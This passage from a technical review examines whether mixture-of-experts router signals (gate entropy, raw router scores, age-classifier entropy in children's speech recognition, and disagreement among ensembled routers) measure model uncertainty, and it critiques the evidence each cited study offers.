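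A more direct test is to withhold the answers that look most uncertain and see whether the rest are more accurate. Saliencro and colleagues did this with a score that combines router entropy and disagreement. On familiar questions, the 80% of answers that scored as least uncertain had an accuracy of 54.2%, barely above the 53.7% for all answers. Ranking the answers by the model's output probabilities did somewhat better, at 55.1%. A perfect ranking would have reached 67%.

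On unfamiliar questions, the combined score beat the output probabilities by 53.5% to 52.0%, though CARE's accuracy was already 53.1% with no answers withheld. The paper describes these questions as "harder-and-flatter" than the originals. If "flatter" refers to the router's weights, the test partly builds in the pattern the method is meant to detect.

The paper also proves that ranking answers by the largest router weight is the best way to decide which to withhold, but the proof assumes that answers become more likely to be right as that weight rises, which is the claim in dispute. To support this assumption, the researchers report that the largest weight tends to be higher for correct answers. However, the averages can differ even when ranking by the weight barely separates right answers from wrong ones, as the withholding test suggests. The researchers acknowledge that the method has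 little information to use if a router gives nearly all its weight to one expert on every token, or spreads it evenly on every token.

Experts in one layer learn together to produce a useful sum, so their outputs may differ because each supplies a different part of it, rather than because the model is uncertain. Saliencro and colleagues instead treat this disagreement as the variance of an ensemble, a group of models that each answer the same question. The improvement from 0.640 to 0.668 suggests that the disagreement is related to unfamiliarity, though only loosely.

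### Raw scores as a measure of confidence

*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses the router's score for an expert to adjust how that expert works. It uses the raw score instead of the softmax share because the share also depends on the competing experts. The two measures can rank the same assignments in opposite ways. If two experts both score 4 for one token, each has a share of 0.5. If they score 1 and −3 for another token, the first expert has a share of 0.98. The first expert's assignment therefore looks more confident for the first token by raw score, but for the second token by share. "Router confidence" has different meanings in this paper and in CARE.

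Many experts contain gates of their own, which let a signal z through if it is positive and mostly block it if it is negative. The method changes how sharp this transition is:

gate(z) = z / (1 + exp(−κz)), with κ = 3^tanh(αs + b),

where s is the router's score and α and b are learned separately for each gate. The usual gate has κ = 1 and turns a signal of −1 into −0.27. With κ = 3 the result is −0.05, and with κ = 1/3 it is −0.42, so a larger κ blocks negative signals more completely.

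Li and colleagues trained models with 8 to 28 layers, training each size and design three times. Their method raised the average score on 22 tests by 0.4 to 1.0 points in seven of eight settings and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. Scores for the same setting often varied by about a point between runs, so no single improvement is convincing, but the overall pattern is encouraging. Removing the part of κ that depends on the router's score eliminated nearly all of the average gain in the two models with the fewest layers.

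The score is therefore probably useful to the expert. But about half the learned values of α were positive and half were negative, so a high score made some gates sharper and others smoother. If the score measured the model's confidence, one might expect a more consistent response. The score is a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, so it may just be a useful extra input. A control that used a different weighted sum would help to settle this. The researchers did not test whether high scores go with correct answers. Their method also leaves the number of active experts unchanged, so the gain does not come from moving compute to difficult tokens.

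### Routing children's speech by age

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware Domain-Routed Mixture-of-Experts Speech-LLM Framework*, built a system that transcribes adults' and children's speech. Like the router in *GEMINUS*, their router is a classifier trained on labelled data, so its weights are probabilities that a recording belongs to each labelled group. The router first identifies the type of recording and then, for one collection of children's speech, whether the child is aged 4–7, 8–10 or 11–15. Each group has its own expert.

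If the age is uncertain, the system blends in a shared expert that the researchers trained on all three age groups:

output = (1 − H) × (age experts) + H × (shared expert),

where H is the entropy of the age probabilities divided by its maximum. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 give the shared expert 20% of the weight. Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give it 76%.

The blend reduced the average word error rate, roughly the number of transcription errors per hundred words, from 11.31 to 11.08. The largest reduction was for the youngest children, from 18.27 to 17.64. The shared expert alone had a higher average error rate, 11.83, so combining the two kinds of expert works better than using either alone. But averaging different models often helps, and Shi and colleagues do not report a version that gives the shared expert the same weight for every recording, so one can't tell how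 much of the gain depends on the entropy.

The router's entropy was lowest for the oldest children, whose speech the system also transcribed most accurately. This may be evidence that the router is less certain when the transcript is more likely to be wrong, or younger children may be harder both to assign to an age group and to transcribe. The paper does not show whether entropy predicts errors among children of the same age.

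For the youngest group, routing by the classifier's age probabilities gave an error rate of 18.27, slightly better than the 18.65 from routing by the children's true ages. Shi and colleagues suggest that children of the same age can be at different stages of speech development. A six-year-old who speaks like a nine-year-old may be better served by an expert for older children, so the classifier can be unsure of a child's age even when the speech is easy to transcribe.

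### Disagreement between several routers

Another way to measure routing uncertainty is to train several routers and see whether they agree. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, trained up to 32 routers together with one set of experts and averaged the routers' weights. They used small networks on two image-classification tasks and two tasks of predicting a number from a table.

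Extra routers reduced the error on three of the four tasks by up to about 10%, with little further benefit beyond 16 routers. On the fourth task, recognising house numbers, a single router was much better than equal weights for all experts, but adding more routers did not consistently help. The researchers conclude that the benefit is mild and is offset by the extra training that more routers require. In Li's thesis, ten separately fine-tuned routers also reduced Granite's calibration gap on OpenBookQA from 0.252 to 0.071.

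Veselý and Jitaru split the error of the combined system into two parts:

combined error = average error with each router alone − disagreement between routers.

Suppose the target is 4.5, and the experts' combined prediction is 3 with one router's weights and 5 with another's. The squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a prediction of 4, with a squared error of 0.25. Each router's prediction is 1 away from 4, so their disagreement, the average squared distance, is 1. Subtracting this from the average error of 1.25 gives the 0.25 error of the averaged prediction. In the experiments, the routers' disagreement increased as more were added, while the average error with each router alone stayed about the same.

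This disagreement is closer to uncertainty about the answer than gate entropy is, because it compares the predictions that result from each router's choices. Two routers that choose different but interchangeable experts count as agreeing. But the formula does not include the right answer, so predictions of 3 and 5 give a disagreement of 1 whether the right answer is 4 or 40, and the disagreement is zero if every router leads to the same wrong prediction. Veselý and Jitaru used disagreement to explain the system's average error, but did not test whether it is larger for the inputs that the system gets wrong.
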